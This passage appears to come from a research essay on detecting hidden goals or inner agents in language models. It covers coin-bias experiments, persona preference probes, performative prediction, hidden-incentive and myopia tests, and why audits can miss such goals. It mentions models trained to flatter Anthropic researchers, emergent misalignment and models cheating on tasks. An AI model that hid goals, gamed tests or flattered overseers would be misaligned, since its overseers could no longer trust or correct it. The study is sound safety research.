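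Another view, the narrative view, is that the network has learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. In such a story, the coin lands the way the Assistant prefers, even though neither the Assistant nor the user controls it.

A router like the one that switched between Alice and Bob could also serve an aim that no character has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to try out characters until one held the user's attention. Marks and colleagues don't apply the router view to the coin result. The view fits that result less naturally, because the Assistant's character is already settled when the coin lands. A router could explain the result only if it also selected among possible users or conversations.

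Some readers of the experiment suggest another possibility, that the Assistant steers text outside its own turn. Characters can do this through the words they write. Suppose a wizard in a generated story writes in a magic book that it will snow tomorrow, and the story has established that whatever the book says comes true. That sentence is now part of the model's input, so the model is more likely to write that it snows. But in the coin prompt, the Assistant hasn't written anything yet, so it can't have influenced the prediction through the text. The network would have to represent the Assistant while predicting the user's words, and the Assistant's preference would have to affect that prediction.

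Marks and colleagues conclude that the result counts against the extreme view that post-trained models are still pure predictors, but does little to distinguish among the other views. The coin is biased toward the outcome the Assistant prefers, and either a network-level goal that matches the Assistant's or a leak of the Assistant's own preference would produce this bias.

### Replications in open models

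In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the experiment on 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Ten harmless tasks and ten harmful ones made 100 task pairs. Each task pair appeared in four versions, which varied which task came first and which was assigned to heads, so a general tendency to predict "heads" or the first task would cancel out. The bias is the average of P(harmless) − P(harmful), which is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin that always lands on the harmless task's side.

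| Post-trained model | Bias | Average probability of the harmless side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.58 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.66 | 83% |

The bias generally grew with model size, but of the two larger Qwen models in the table, the larger had the weaker bias. Gemma 3 4B had a slight bias toward the harmful side, which Nguyen could not explain. The base models had almost no bias at any size, except for a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Even that bias may not require a goal, since base models' training data now includes text about earlier AI assistants.

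OLMo, a family of open models, comes with saved copies from each stage of post-training. For the ordinary chat model, the bias started at about 0.10 in the base model and did not rise when the model learned from example answers. It rose to about 0.40 at the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two responses. A sister model, trained to reason at length before answering, went through the same stages and stayed near the base value. Its DPO pairs compared good and bad reasoning, while the chat model's compared ways for an assistant to behave. This suggests that the bias came from learning how the Assistant should behave rather than from DPO itself.

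Nguyen also read provisional predictions from OLMo's intermediate layers. In the base model, the bias rose to 0.31 late in the network before the final layers reduced it to 0.10. Even odds in the output therefore don't mean that the network treats the two tasks alike internally. Representing which task most people would find repugnant is useful for predicting human writing, but not for predicting a coin flip. Maia-2 similarly represented threats that the players it was predicting overlooked.

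To check that the bias reflects the Assistant's own preferences, Nguyen asked six post-trained models which task in each pair they would rather perform. The models always picked the harmless task, but by different margins. The harmful tasks that a model rejected most strongly also tended to bias its coin the most, with a correlation of 0.62 across the six models.

In the most informative variation, Nguyen changed the Assistant by using models that other researchers had trained to give reckless advice about extreme sports, finance or medicine. Such narrow training can make an assistant malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Llama 3.1 8B, sports and finance training reversed the bias, from 0.08 to −0.14 and −0.17 respectively, and medical training removed it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, sports and finance training each reduced it from 0.62 to about 0.11. The 32-billion-parameter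 Qwen changed the least.

The user messages in this extra training were ordinary, harmless requests, so the models had no new reason to expect malicious users. Standard safety training includes malicious users to teach the Assistant to refuse them, but a model that learned about users from it should expect more harmful requests, and the coin was biased toward fewer. The bias seems to follow the Assistant's character.

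That is evidence against a fixed goal unrelated to the Assistant, because such a goal should have survived the retraining. It is much weaker evidence against a network-level goal that post-training had copied from the Assistant, because further training could change the Assistant and the copied goal together. Nguyen similarly distinguishes a character whose influence has spread from a predictor that has itself become more goal-directed, and says the results can't show which of these happened.

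### Other signs of leakage

Post-trained models also process their own Assistant's text differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five post-trained models read their own and each other's answers to the same questions. Every model predicted the next word with less uncertainty when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference.

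The copy of OLMo saved after training on example answers recognized its own text in this sense only in the assistant's turn, but the copy saved after DPO also did so in the user's turn and in text without chat formatting. Nguyen's coin also became biased at the DPO stage. When Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama other characters, such as a pirate or a scientist, its uncertainty was low if the same character had written the text and lowest if that character was the default Assistant.

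These results make leakage more plausible because they show another effect of post-training that starts in the Assistant's turn and spreads beyond it. But the effect is on confidence, which is different from preference. Even the base model became more certain after a run of unsurprising words, and post-training may have strengthened that tendency without giving the network a goal.

Leakage might also explain why post-trained models play villains poorly. In *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), models played 800 characters from fiction, and an AI rater deducted points whenever they fell out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training and report that models with especially strong safety training did particularly badly.

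However, the models often replaced the villains' subtle manipulation with crude aggression. If the Assistant's kindness had affected the villains, they should have become kinder. The models may have avoided deceit in particular, or manipulation may be harder to write than aggression. Running the same test on base models would help tell these explanations apart, because base models have no safety training that could change how they write villains.

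### One preference direction, seven characters

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closest to directly searching for a preference that different characters share. They had the post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, then used its choices to score each of 6,000 tasks. They did this for the default Assistant and for six characters described in the prompt. The characters included a mathematician who has no patience for creative writing, a slacker who picks whatever takes the least effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting.

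The choices changed with the character. Kross's scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, and most correlations among the other characters' scores were weak. If the network had a strong preference of its own among these tasks, the characters' scores should have been more similar.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a probe to predict the Assistant's scores from the network's activations. On activations from the Kross prompt, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with Kross's scores, although the Assistant's own scores were negatively correlated with Kross's. The direction the probe found also controlled choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's, the network chose the first task about 95% of the time, averaged over the six prompted characters. With the signs reversed, that fell to about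 5%.

This direction seems to represent how much the current character likes something, so it is another goal slot. A network-level goal would be a bias in what fills the slot. In open-ended writing, steering along the same direction made Kross crueler but didn't make the Assistant cruel.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for such a bias. They trained a probe on one character, applied it to another, and examined what remained in its predictions after accounting for the second character's preferences. The remainder had a correlation of 0.67 with the training character's preferences and 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they also accounted for the training character's preferences, the Assistant's correlation did not stand out from those of several other characters, and the mathematician's was slightly higher. They found no clear sign of a preference common to all the characters.

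The search covered only preferences resembling those of the seven known characters, so it could have missed a goal unlike any of theirs. It also included no base model for comparison. Other models may represent preferences differently. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadist into the parameters of Qwen 3.5 122B, a probe for the Assistant barely predicted the sadist's preferences, and vice versa, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. In a much smaller Llama model, a probe for the Assistant did work for characters trained into the parameters.

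### A fuller test

An experimenter could combine Nguyen's coin with Gilg and colleagues' characters. The texts would describe fair random events, such as coin tosses, dice rolls or drawn lots, that decide between two outcomes. They would involve very different people, such as a ship's cook, a bishop and a clerk, and would use both familiar and unfamiliar formats, including logbooks, court transcripts and tables of lottery results. For each pair of outcomes, equal numbers of characters would want each outcome, and others would have no preference. The base and post-trained versions of each model would read the same texts.

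Let y be the model's P(A) − P(B), averaged over which side of the coin leads to A. The experimenter would fit

y = r + a·g + b,

where g is 1 if the character wants A, −1 if the character wants B, and 0 otherwise. The term b is the effect of the format and averages to zero over all formats. The number a measures how far the coin obeys the character's wishes, and r is the shared residual preference, the part of the bias that stays the same whoever is in the text.

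Suppose the post-trained model's y is 0.30 for characters who want A, −0.10 for those who want B and 0.10 for the indifferent ones. Then a is 0.20 and r is 0.10. If the base model's y is 0.20, −0.20 and 0 for the same groups, its a is also 0.20 but its r is zero. In this example, both models predict that chance events will tend to turn out the way the character wants, as they often do in fiction, but only the post-trained model has a preference that persists when the character changes.

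A positive r could still come from the wording, so the experimenter should reword the outcomes and reverse which words lead to which outcome, as in the lamp experiment. Interviews with the characters, like those in *ANIMASK*, would show whether the model was still playing the Assistant. The test also needs many different outcomes, not just many prompts. Nguyen's 400 prompts reused the same 20 tasks, so they provided far fewer than 400 independent observations.

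Three variations would help distinguish between the explanations of the original result. The first gives a tedious but harmless task to someone other than the Assistant. The second uses the prompt to give the Assistant the opposite preference. The third uses outcomes that the default Assistant doesn't care about.

| Explanation | Tedious task falls to someone else | Assistant has the opposite preference | Default Assistant doesn't care |
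|---|---|---|---|
| The default Assistant's traits leak into other text | Bias remains | Bias mostly remains | No bias |
| The Assistant in the prompt steers the text, or the story favors it | Bias disappears | Bias reverses | No bias |
| The network has a goal of its own | Depends on the goal | Bias remains | Bias possible |

Only the last column can clearly separate leakage from a network-level goal, and so far the coin experiments have tested only harmful tasks, about which the Assistant cares a great deal. An experimenter could cover many outcomes at once by estimating r for each of them and calculating

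s = r − βu,

where u is the default Assistant's preference for that outcome, measured from its choices, and β is the slope that best predicts r from u. The remainder s is the part of the shared preference that the Assistant doesn't explain.

Most of s would be noise, so the experimenter would calculate it twice, using different characters and formats each time. If the two sets of remainders agreed, the network would have a preference that unrelated characters share and the Assistant lacks. This preference might only be a habit, like the caution in *ANIMASK*, but researchers would know which outcomes to investigate with the lamp experiment and patching. If the remainders didn't agree, the network would be unlikely to have a strong preference about any of the tested outcomes, provided the same analysis could detect a weak preference planted by extra training.

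A null result would be weaker evidence against goals that concern only events outside the text. The coin in a lottery table doesn't affect those events, so a network with such goals would have a reason to bias its prediction of the coin only if someone was going to read the prediction and act on it.

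## Predictions that influence what they predict

A coin lands the same way whatever a language model predicts, but a forecast that a bank will collapse can help to bring the bank down. Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes the probability p that a certain bank will collapse this year. If p is below 0.5, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the bank collapses with probability 0.05. If p is 0.5 or more, many of them withdraw it, and the probability of collapse is 0.6. Let f(p) be the probability of collapse once people have read the forecast p. A forecast is self-consistent if

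p = f(p),

which means that it is still correct after publication. This bank has two self-consistent forecasts, 0.05 and 0.6. A forecast of 0.3 is not self-consistent, because publishing it makes the true probability 0.05.

Both self-consistent forecasts are accurate, but the expected log loss is about 0.20 for the forecast of 0.05 and about 0.67 for the forecast of 0.6, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than one close to a coin toss. If a predictor systematically published the forecast with the easier outcome, that would suggest it was using its influence over the depositors.

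### Retraining and anticipation

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. One of their examples is a lender that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

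PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. The bank's two self-consistent forecasts are both stable, but only 0.05 is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the forecast with the smallest expected error may not be self-consistent, meaning that it may not match the probability that results from publishing it. In a simplified version of their example, with invented numbers, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the published probability of heads. A model that starts at 0.5 and retrains on the results moves to 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748, and settles at 0.75, where the forecast is exactly right and the expected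 squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 has a smaller expected error of 0.1833, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The error is smaller because the higher forecast makes heads more likely, so the coin becomes more predictable, and this outweighs the error added by exaggerating.

Retraining never reaches 0.833, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. More generally, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining leads at best to stability, and that a learner has to anticipate its own effects to minimize performative risk. A predictor that published 0.833 would therefore be suspicious. It would also be miscalibrated, so Porby's tests for biased predictions could detect it, though they could not detect a choice between the bank's two self-consistent forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that even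 a predictor that satisfies a demanding form of calibration can have the highest possible performative risk.

These differences are hard to detect when a prediction has little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model, retraining converges to a single stable point, and the optimum lies close to it. An experimenter therefore needs a prediction with a strong effect, like the one on the depositors.

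In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people who work on a powerful predictor argue about this problem. An intern argues that several forecasts might fulfill themselves, so the machine would have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs toward what has already happened, and that this process might cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of such a cycle, in which an event happens whenever its forecast is below 0.5 and never happens otherwise. A traffic jam that drivers can avoid might behave this way. No forecast of the event fulfills itself, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

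A predictor might also model the feedback without using it. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considers a machine whose model of the world includes the Predict-O-Matic but doesn't identify it as the machine itself. Such a machine could predict how depositors respond to published forecasts without taking into account that they will read the one it is about to produce.

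### When the easier outcome is evidence

A predictor can also end up at the easier outcome by accident. Suppose a simple program tracks 20 independent banks, all like the one above, and publishes the share that collapsed as its forecast for each of them next year. If the forecast starts at 0.6, fewer than half of the banks will collapse in about one year in eight. After such a year, the next forecast is below 0.5, so the depositors calm down and the true probability drops to 0.05. The forecast would return to the higher level only if at least ten of the 20 banks collapsed in one year, and the chance of that is now about one in 100 million. The program will almost certainly end up at the forecast with the lower loss, although it doesn't choose forecasts to reduce its loss.

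An experimenter could distinguish this drift from a preference by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. When the forecast is 0.05, two or more of the 20 banks collapse in about a quarter of years, which is now enough to start a panic. Once the forecast reaches 0.6, it becomes extremely unlikely to return. The program therefore drifts to 0.6, whereas a predictor that used its influence to reduce its loss would still publish 0.05.

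A language model's forecast may also depend on the character it is writing as. If the model is completing a central bank's report, it may write 5% because a central banker would want to prevent a panic. The experimenter could therefore make the outcome that is easier to predict the one a central banker would want to avoid. Suppose the probability of collapse is 0.4 after any forecast below 0.9, and 0.95 after any higher one. The losses are again about 0.67 and 0.20, but the lower loss now requires a near-certain collapse.

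| Self-consistent forecasts | Threshold | Program that copies last year's share | Character who wants to save the bank | Predictor that uses its influence to reduce its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 and 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

The predictor that uses its influence behaves differently from the other two only in the last version. A character who had bet on the bank's collapse would also publish 0.95, so the experimenter would still have to vary the forecaster, as in the lamp experiment. The experimenter would also have to check that the model understood the rule, for example by asking it to list both self-consistent forecasts. A network with some other goal might choose the outcome that is harder to predict, so this test mainly detects a preference for easy predictions.

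### Krueger's unit tests

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning methods would exploit an influence that their designers wanted them to ignore. They call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. For example, a system that predicts which articles people will click on could improve its accuracy by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. That incentive is present but may be hidden from a system that learns only from the accuracy of each separate prediction.

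In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has a larger error on that number, about 1.25, but none on the first, which is now always zero.

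The better-known test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past and future self. The reward depends on the present action and the previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, whatever the agent did last time. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The experimenters set the learning method to count only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test, because it has responded to an incentive that was supposed to be hidden.

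| Learning method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the prediction problem | Passed |
| The same, with population-based training | Often failed |
| REINFORCE on the dilemma | Passed |
| The same, with population-based training | Often failed, especially with large populations and frequent selection |
| The same, with a second REINFORCE process on top | Failed when the second process counted more than one step |
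| Q-learning on the dilemma | Failed in 10 of 30 runs from a special starting point, and otherwise passed |

REINFORCE makes actions more likely when a high reward follows them. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. A learner that cooperated a moment ago has a higher reward now, so it tends to survive and be copied, even though its own learning rule uses only the present reward.

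Q-learning fails for a different reason. It keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. An agent that has been cooperating mostly receives the 0 for cooperating twice, and one that has been defecting mostly receives the −0.5 for defecting twice. This makes cooperation look better than it is, because each action tends to follow the same action one step earlier. Krueger and colleagues produced the failures only by giving the agent an artificial memory of defecting twice and starting it in the state that follows cooperation; without these, it always learned to defect.

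Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where readers become more interested in whatever articles the site shows them, and where satisfied readers return more often. Population-based training made the site's predictions more accurate, but also made readers' interests change faster and further. In the two unit tests, rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited another learner, mostly prevented failure. This did not work on the news site.

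A system can fail these tests without containing an inner agent. In the dilemma trained with REINFORCE, the policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, which is too simple to encode a goal or a model of the future. The outer selection process favored that number because of its later effects. So behavior that exploits an influence can show what the training process selected for without showing that the trained system plans.

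The successes are informative about language models because base models learn by ordinary gradient descent on recorded text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this training consequence-blind, because the model's actions have no causal effect on its training data. Developers compare several training runs and keep the better ones, which is a weak form of outer selection. But if they score the runs on recorded text, a model can't improve its score by influencing anything.

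### Giving the test to a language model

Krueger has proposed using the dilemma to check whether a pretrained language model is blind to consequences. But the test was designed for learning methods, which receive a reward. A finished model needs another source of information about the goal.

The experimenter could explain the game and its rewards in a prompt. Krueger expects a failure on this version to be hard to interpret, because it might depend heavily on the wording. Alternatively, the experimenter could train the model on the game by reinforcement that counts only the current reward, and see whether it still learns to cooperate. Krueger would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign, and would recommend extreme caution in running it at all. A sufficiently capable model might recognize the test, because the paper describing it is probably in the model's training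 data. Krueger therefore suggests building more complicated environments on the same principle.

A commenter objected that a model might cooperate because it was simulating an agent that cares about consequences, and that nobody could distinguish the model's own behavior from such a simulation. The commenter suggested looking for a behavior that results from a surprisingly wide range of prompts. Krueger replied by suggesting tests far from the model's training data, perhaps in an invented language, where simple imitation would be less likely to carry over.

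The objection is very strong against the prompted version. Much of the extensive writing about the prisoner's dilemma praises cooperation, so a model that predicts such text should often cooperate. Reinforcement weakens the objection because it penalizes cooperation, but a habit of cooperating might survive the penalty. Suppose the model starts out cooperating 99% of the time. In the simple policy used by Krueger and colleagues, the expected change at each step is proportional to the probability of cooperating times the probability of defecting. Learning would therefore be about 25 times slower at first than if the model started at 50%, and the experimenter might stop before the habit disappeared.

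It would help to give the actions neutral names and to run a second version that swaps which action raises the next reward, like the reversed rule in the lamp experiment. The experimenter should also make both actions give the same immediate reward, as Krueger and colleagues did in one variation. A short-sighted learner would then have no reason to prefer either action, so even a weak concern for the future should produce a consistent preference across many runs. Repeating the experiment on networks with random starting weights would show how much of that preference comes from the reinforcement method and how much from pretraining.

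### Tests of myopia

Researchers often call a system myopic if it ignores later consequences, but they apply the word to several properties. *Conditioning Predictive Models* by Hubinger and colleagues treats a predictor as myopic if each of its outputs is the best prediction it can make, rather than one chosen to make later predictions easier. A pure predictor that is myopic in this sense would never turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

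Murphy and Kinniment (2022) used a similar definition, on which a non-myopic language model accepts a higher loss on the next token to get a lower total loss over the whole continuation. They tested four base versions of GPT-3 and the corresponding InstructGPT models, which were early versions post-trained to follow instructions. A typical prompt asked the model to choose at random between answer A, a string of profanity and conspiracy theories, and answer B, "Hi, I am here to help". The letters are harmless, so Murphy and Kinniment initially thought that a model would avoid "A" only if it anticipated the text that followed.

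Across 1,088 prompts, the base models gave the two letters nearly equal probabilities on average. Three of the four InstructGPT models favored the harmless answer but showed almost no preference when both answers were harmless or both were toxic. The prompts combined about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so they were far from independent, as Murphy and Kinniment acknowledge.

They also concluded that the experiment could not distinguish myopic models from non-myopic ones. A myopic model could learn to avoid any letter that appears next to toxic text in the prompt, regardless of what it would write afterward. Their proposed follow-up compares prompts where the letter is a complete answer with prompts where the model would be expected to repeat the whole answer. In one of these prompts, a fair coin decides which answer to give. They argued that a model would be showing non-myopia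 if it avoided "A" more strongly when it would have to write out the profanity.

In the discussion of their post, *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, one reader doubted even this. If a prompt describes an AI assistant that never says anything offensive, an accurate next-token predictor will give "A" a low probability, because this assistant would rarely choose an answer that leads to profanity. Murphy and Kinniment agreed that this would be consistent with myopia, but thought the same behavior would be more suspicious without such a prompt. The reader then asked about a model trained to imitate the prompted model's answers. It would avoid "A" even without the prompt, and its training need not have rewarded it for sacrificing accuracy.

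That objection applies especially to the InstructGPT models. Murphy and Kinniment had expected non-myopia to come from training that rewards whole answers, but they note that OpenAI trained most of these models to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated model answers. The newer coin experiments by Marks and colleagues and by Nguyen also leave the question open, because they did not test whether a model would accept lower accuracy on one token to predict later ones more accurately.

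Other readers argued that language models obviously aren't myopic because they have to represent "orangutan" before they can choose between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen later found such a mechanism, but it doesn't count as non-myopic on Murphy and Kinniment's definition, because the model represents the later word to predict the article. The pre-caching that Wu and colleagues measured doesn't count either, because it doesn't shift the present prediction to make later ones easier.

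A footnote to Murphy and Kinniment's post describes a better test for base models. Suppose a word appears 10,000 times in the training data. It is followed 9,999 times by ordinary English and once by a strange symbol that introduces a long string of repeated letters. A myopic predictor should give the symbol a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A predictor that favored easy continuations should give it a much higher probability, since the letters after it can be predicted with almost no loss. If ordinary text has a loss of 3 per token, 100 tokens have a total loss of 300, so even a slight tendency to trade present accuracy for later ease should produce a large effect. The experimenter would have to measure the probability of the symbol itself, because language models can fall into repetitive loops for other reasons.

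Failing this test would be only weak evidence that a model has goals about the world. As another commenter pointed out, a user can remove most myopia within a sentence by using beam search, a procedure outside the network that keeps several partial continuations and chooses the one with the highest total probability. It would be surprising if that made the model much more dangerous. A network could also prefer text that is easy to predict without preferring events that are easy to predict. The bank test would be more relevant to safety because the predictor in that test can make its task easier only by changing what people do.

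### Influence through training data

Predictions can also affect the world by becoming training data. If people publish stories in which AI systems deceive their makers, later models may learn to predict deceptive AI characters. When a model writes some of those stories, its training is no longer fully consequence-blind, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out. But this loop can change later models without any network choosing to change them.

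Suppose the AI misbehaves in 60% of the stories people write. A model learns this share exactly, but its users sample at a temperature of 0.5, which raises the share in its own stories to about 69%. If the next model trains on equal numbers of human and model-written stories, it will learn a share of about 65%. If later models train the same way, the learned share approaches 75%. It stabilizes there because sampling then produces misbehavior in 90% of the model's stories, and the average of 60% and 90% is 75%. The increase comes from the sampling temperature, since each model does nothing but predict its training data accurately.

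An experimenter could study this route by varying only the text about AI in the training data and comparing the resulting models. A difference would show that the text affects which AI characters a model predicts, and perhaps which character post-training then strengthens. It would not show that the earlier model wrote its stories in order to influence the later one. To test that, the experimenter would have to tell a fixed model whether its text will enter the next training set, and check whether hearing that it will shifts the model's stories toward the same outcome, even when the character writing them has no interest in future models.

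## What a failed search for inner agents would show

Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference shared by all seven of their characters, and most of Nguyen's base models treated the coin as nearly fair. Such null results are more reassuring when the test has more power, meaning a higher probability of detecting an inner agent if one existed.

Suppose a researcher thinks that 10% of networks like the one under study contain an inner agent. Out of 1,000 such networks, 100 have one. A test with a power of 30% catches 30 of these and misses 70. If it never raises a false alarm, it also clears the other 900, so 970 networks pass, and about 7% of those contain an inner agent. A test with a power of 90% misses only 10, so 910 networks pass and about 1% of them contain an inner agent. In general, if p is the prior probability and w is the power,

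P(inner agent | nothing found) = p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)].

A researcher who started at 50% would end at about 41% after the weaker test and 9% after the stronger one.

False alarms have little effect on the value of a null result. If the weaker test wrongly flagged 5% of the clean networks, the chance that a network with a null result still contains an inner agent would be 7.6% instead of 7.2%. False alarms matter much more for a positive result, because the test would flag 45 clean networks along with 30 that contain inner agents.

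Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. Seven tests that each have a power of 30% would all miss the same inner agent only about 8% of the time. But if 40% of possible inner agents are undetectable by any of these tests, the probability of an inner agent can't fall below about 4%, however many of the tests the researcher runs.

A similar calculation applies to repeated trials on one network. Suppose an experimenter gives a model 300 independent prompts, and it never shows the suspected behavior. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the experimenter can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If the 300 prompts reuse the same 20 tasks, they may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials, and the experimenter could then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

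The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. A network that pursued its goal only in text about power failures at data centers might never do so in 300 prompts taken from novels. And 1% is a high rate for a widely used system. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have a 99.7% chance of not appearing in 300 trials, but would occur about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations.

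Prompts written for a test can differ from real use in ways the experimenter doesn't intend. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to distinguish an automated auditor's transcripts from real interactions. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. This didn't significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks, so the artificial prompts may not have hidden that behavior. Artificial prompts could still hide a goal that a network pursues only when it has a real opportunity.

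### Ways to miss an inner agent

Researchers can look for the wrong kind of computation. The Sokoban network searches without representing a complete imagined board, so a researcher who equated search with imagining whole boards would have missed it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that nobody has a systematic method for choosing which algorithms to look for in a network. In practice, researchers have proposed a few by hand.

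Researchers can also look for the right thing with probes or sparse autoencoders that can't detect it. Behavioral tests don't solve this problem, because later layers can override a computation before it affects the output, as happened with sacrifices in the chess network Leela.

Some behavior appears only in rare settings. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. An AI investigator that could chat with these models rarely found this behavior. When it also had a tool that made the models write the user's side of many conversations, it identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked because the imagined users often claimed to work at Anthropic. None of the tools for reading or changing activations helped.

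Finally, a mechanism may appear only in larger networks. Ma and Rui found that the line break affected the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in Gemma-3-12B. A researcher who tested only the smaller model would have been wrong to extend its valid null result to the larger one. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could give networks more opportunity to develop agency that doesn't come from any character, although they saw no clear sign of this as post-training grew during 2025.

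### The bias toward familiar representations

Marks and colleagues give several reasons to think that researchers will be able to inspect AI assistants for dangerous traits. Post-training seems to reuse representations the network learned from human writing, so a researcher can study how a base model represents lying characters and look for the same pattern of activity when the assistant answers a question. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, which suggests that many features keep their meaning.

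But they also warn that reused representations may be easier to interpret than ones the network learned from scratch in post-training. This could create a streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. For example, suppose half of a model's features are reused and half are new, and researchers can interpret 80% of the reused features but only 20% of the new ones. Then 80% of the features they can interpret will be reused, and they may conclude that post-training adds little.

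This bias is especially serious in a search for inner agents. If the assistant's ambition resembles that of ambitious people in novels, researchers have plenty of text to build a probe from. They might have none for an inner agent whose goal is unlike any character's. The methods would then work better on characters' goals than on a goal of the network itself, so finding many characters' goals but none of the network's own would be weak evidence that the network has no goal.

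A similar bias could affect studies of base models. Nearly every probe begins with a label that people can apply, such as a subgoal or a player's rating. Methods such as sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but someone still has to work out what each feature means.

### More than one explanation of the same network

A researcher may also stop looking after finding an explanation that involves no goal. But a network can have more than one correct explanation, so another might involve a goal. Méloux and colleagues found multiple correct explanations even in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of their networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for each of the two combinations that should give 1.

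Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, then tested the possible explanations of its behavior. Many parts of the network could reproduce its output perfectly by themselves, and each part had several consistent interpretations. They also tested whether changing a variable in each of two candidate algorithms had the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched the network in several places.

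*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied a related question in three base language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that require two steps. To answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*, for example, a model first has to identify Simba as the main character. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question whose answer is "Simba". This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

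Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Across the three models, patching the whole group changed the preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Finding one set of neurons that controls an answer therefore doesn't show that no other set can. Yavuz also cites earlier research in which backup components took over when experimenters disabled the main ones. If a goal had such backups, disabling one copy might have little effect, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the goal.

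The same study shows that a positive result can also mislead. In a smaller model, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons also mattered for reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from other questions about capitals, the preference barely changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. A supposed "goal neuron" could pass the usual checks for the same reason.

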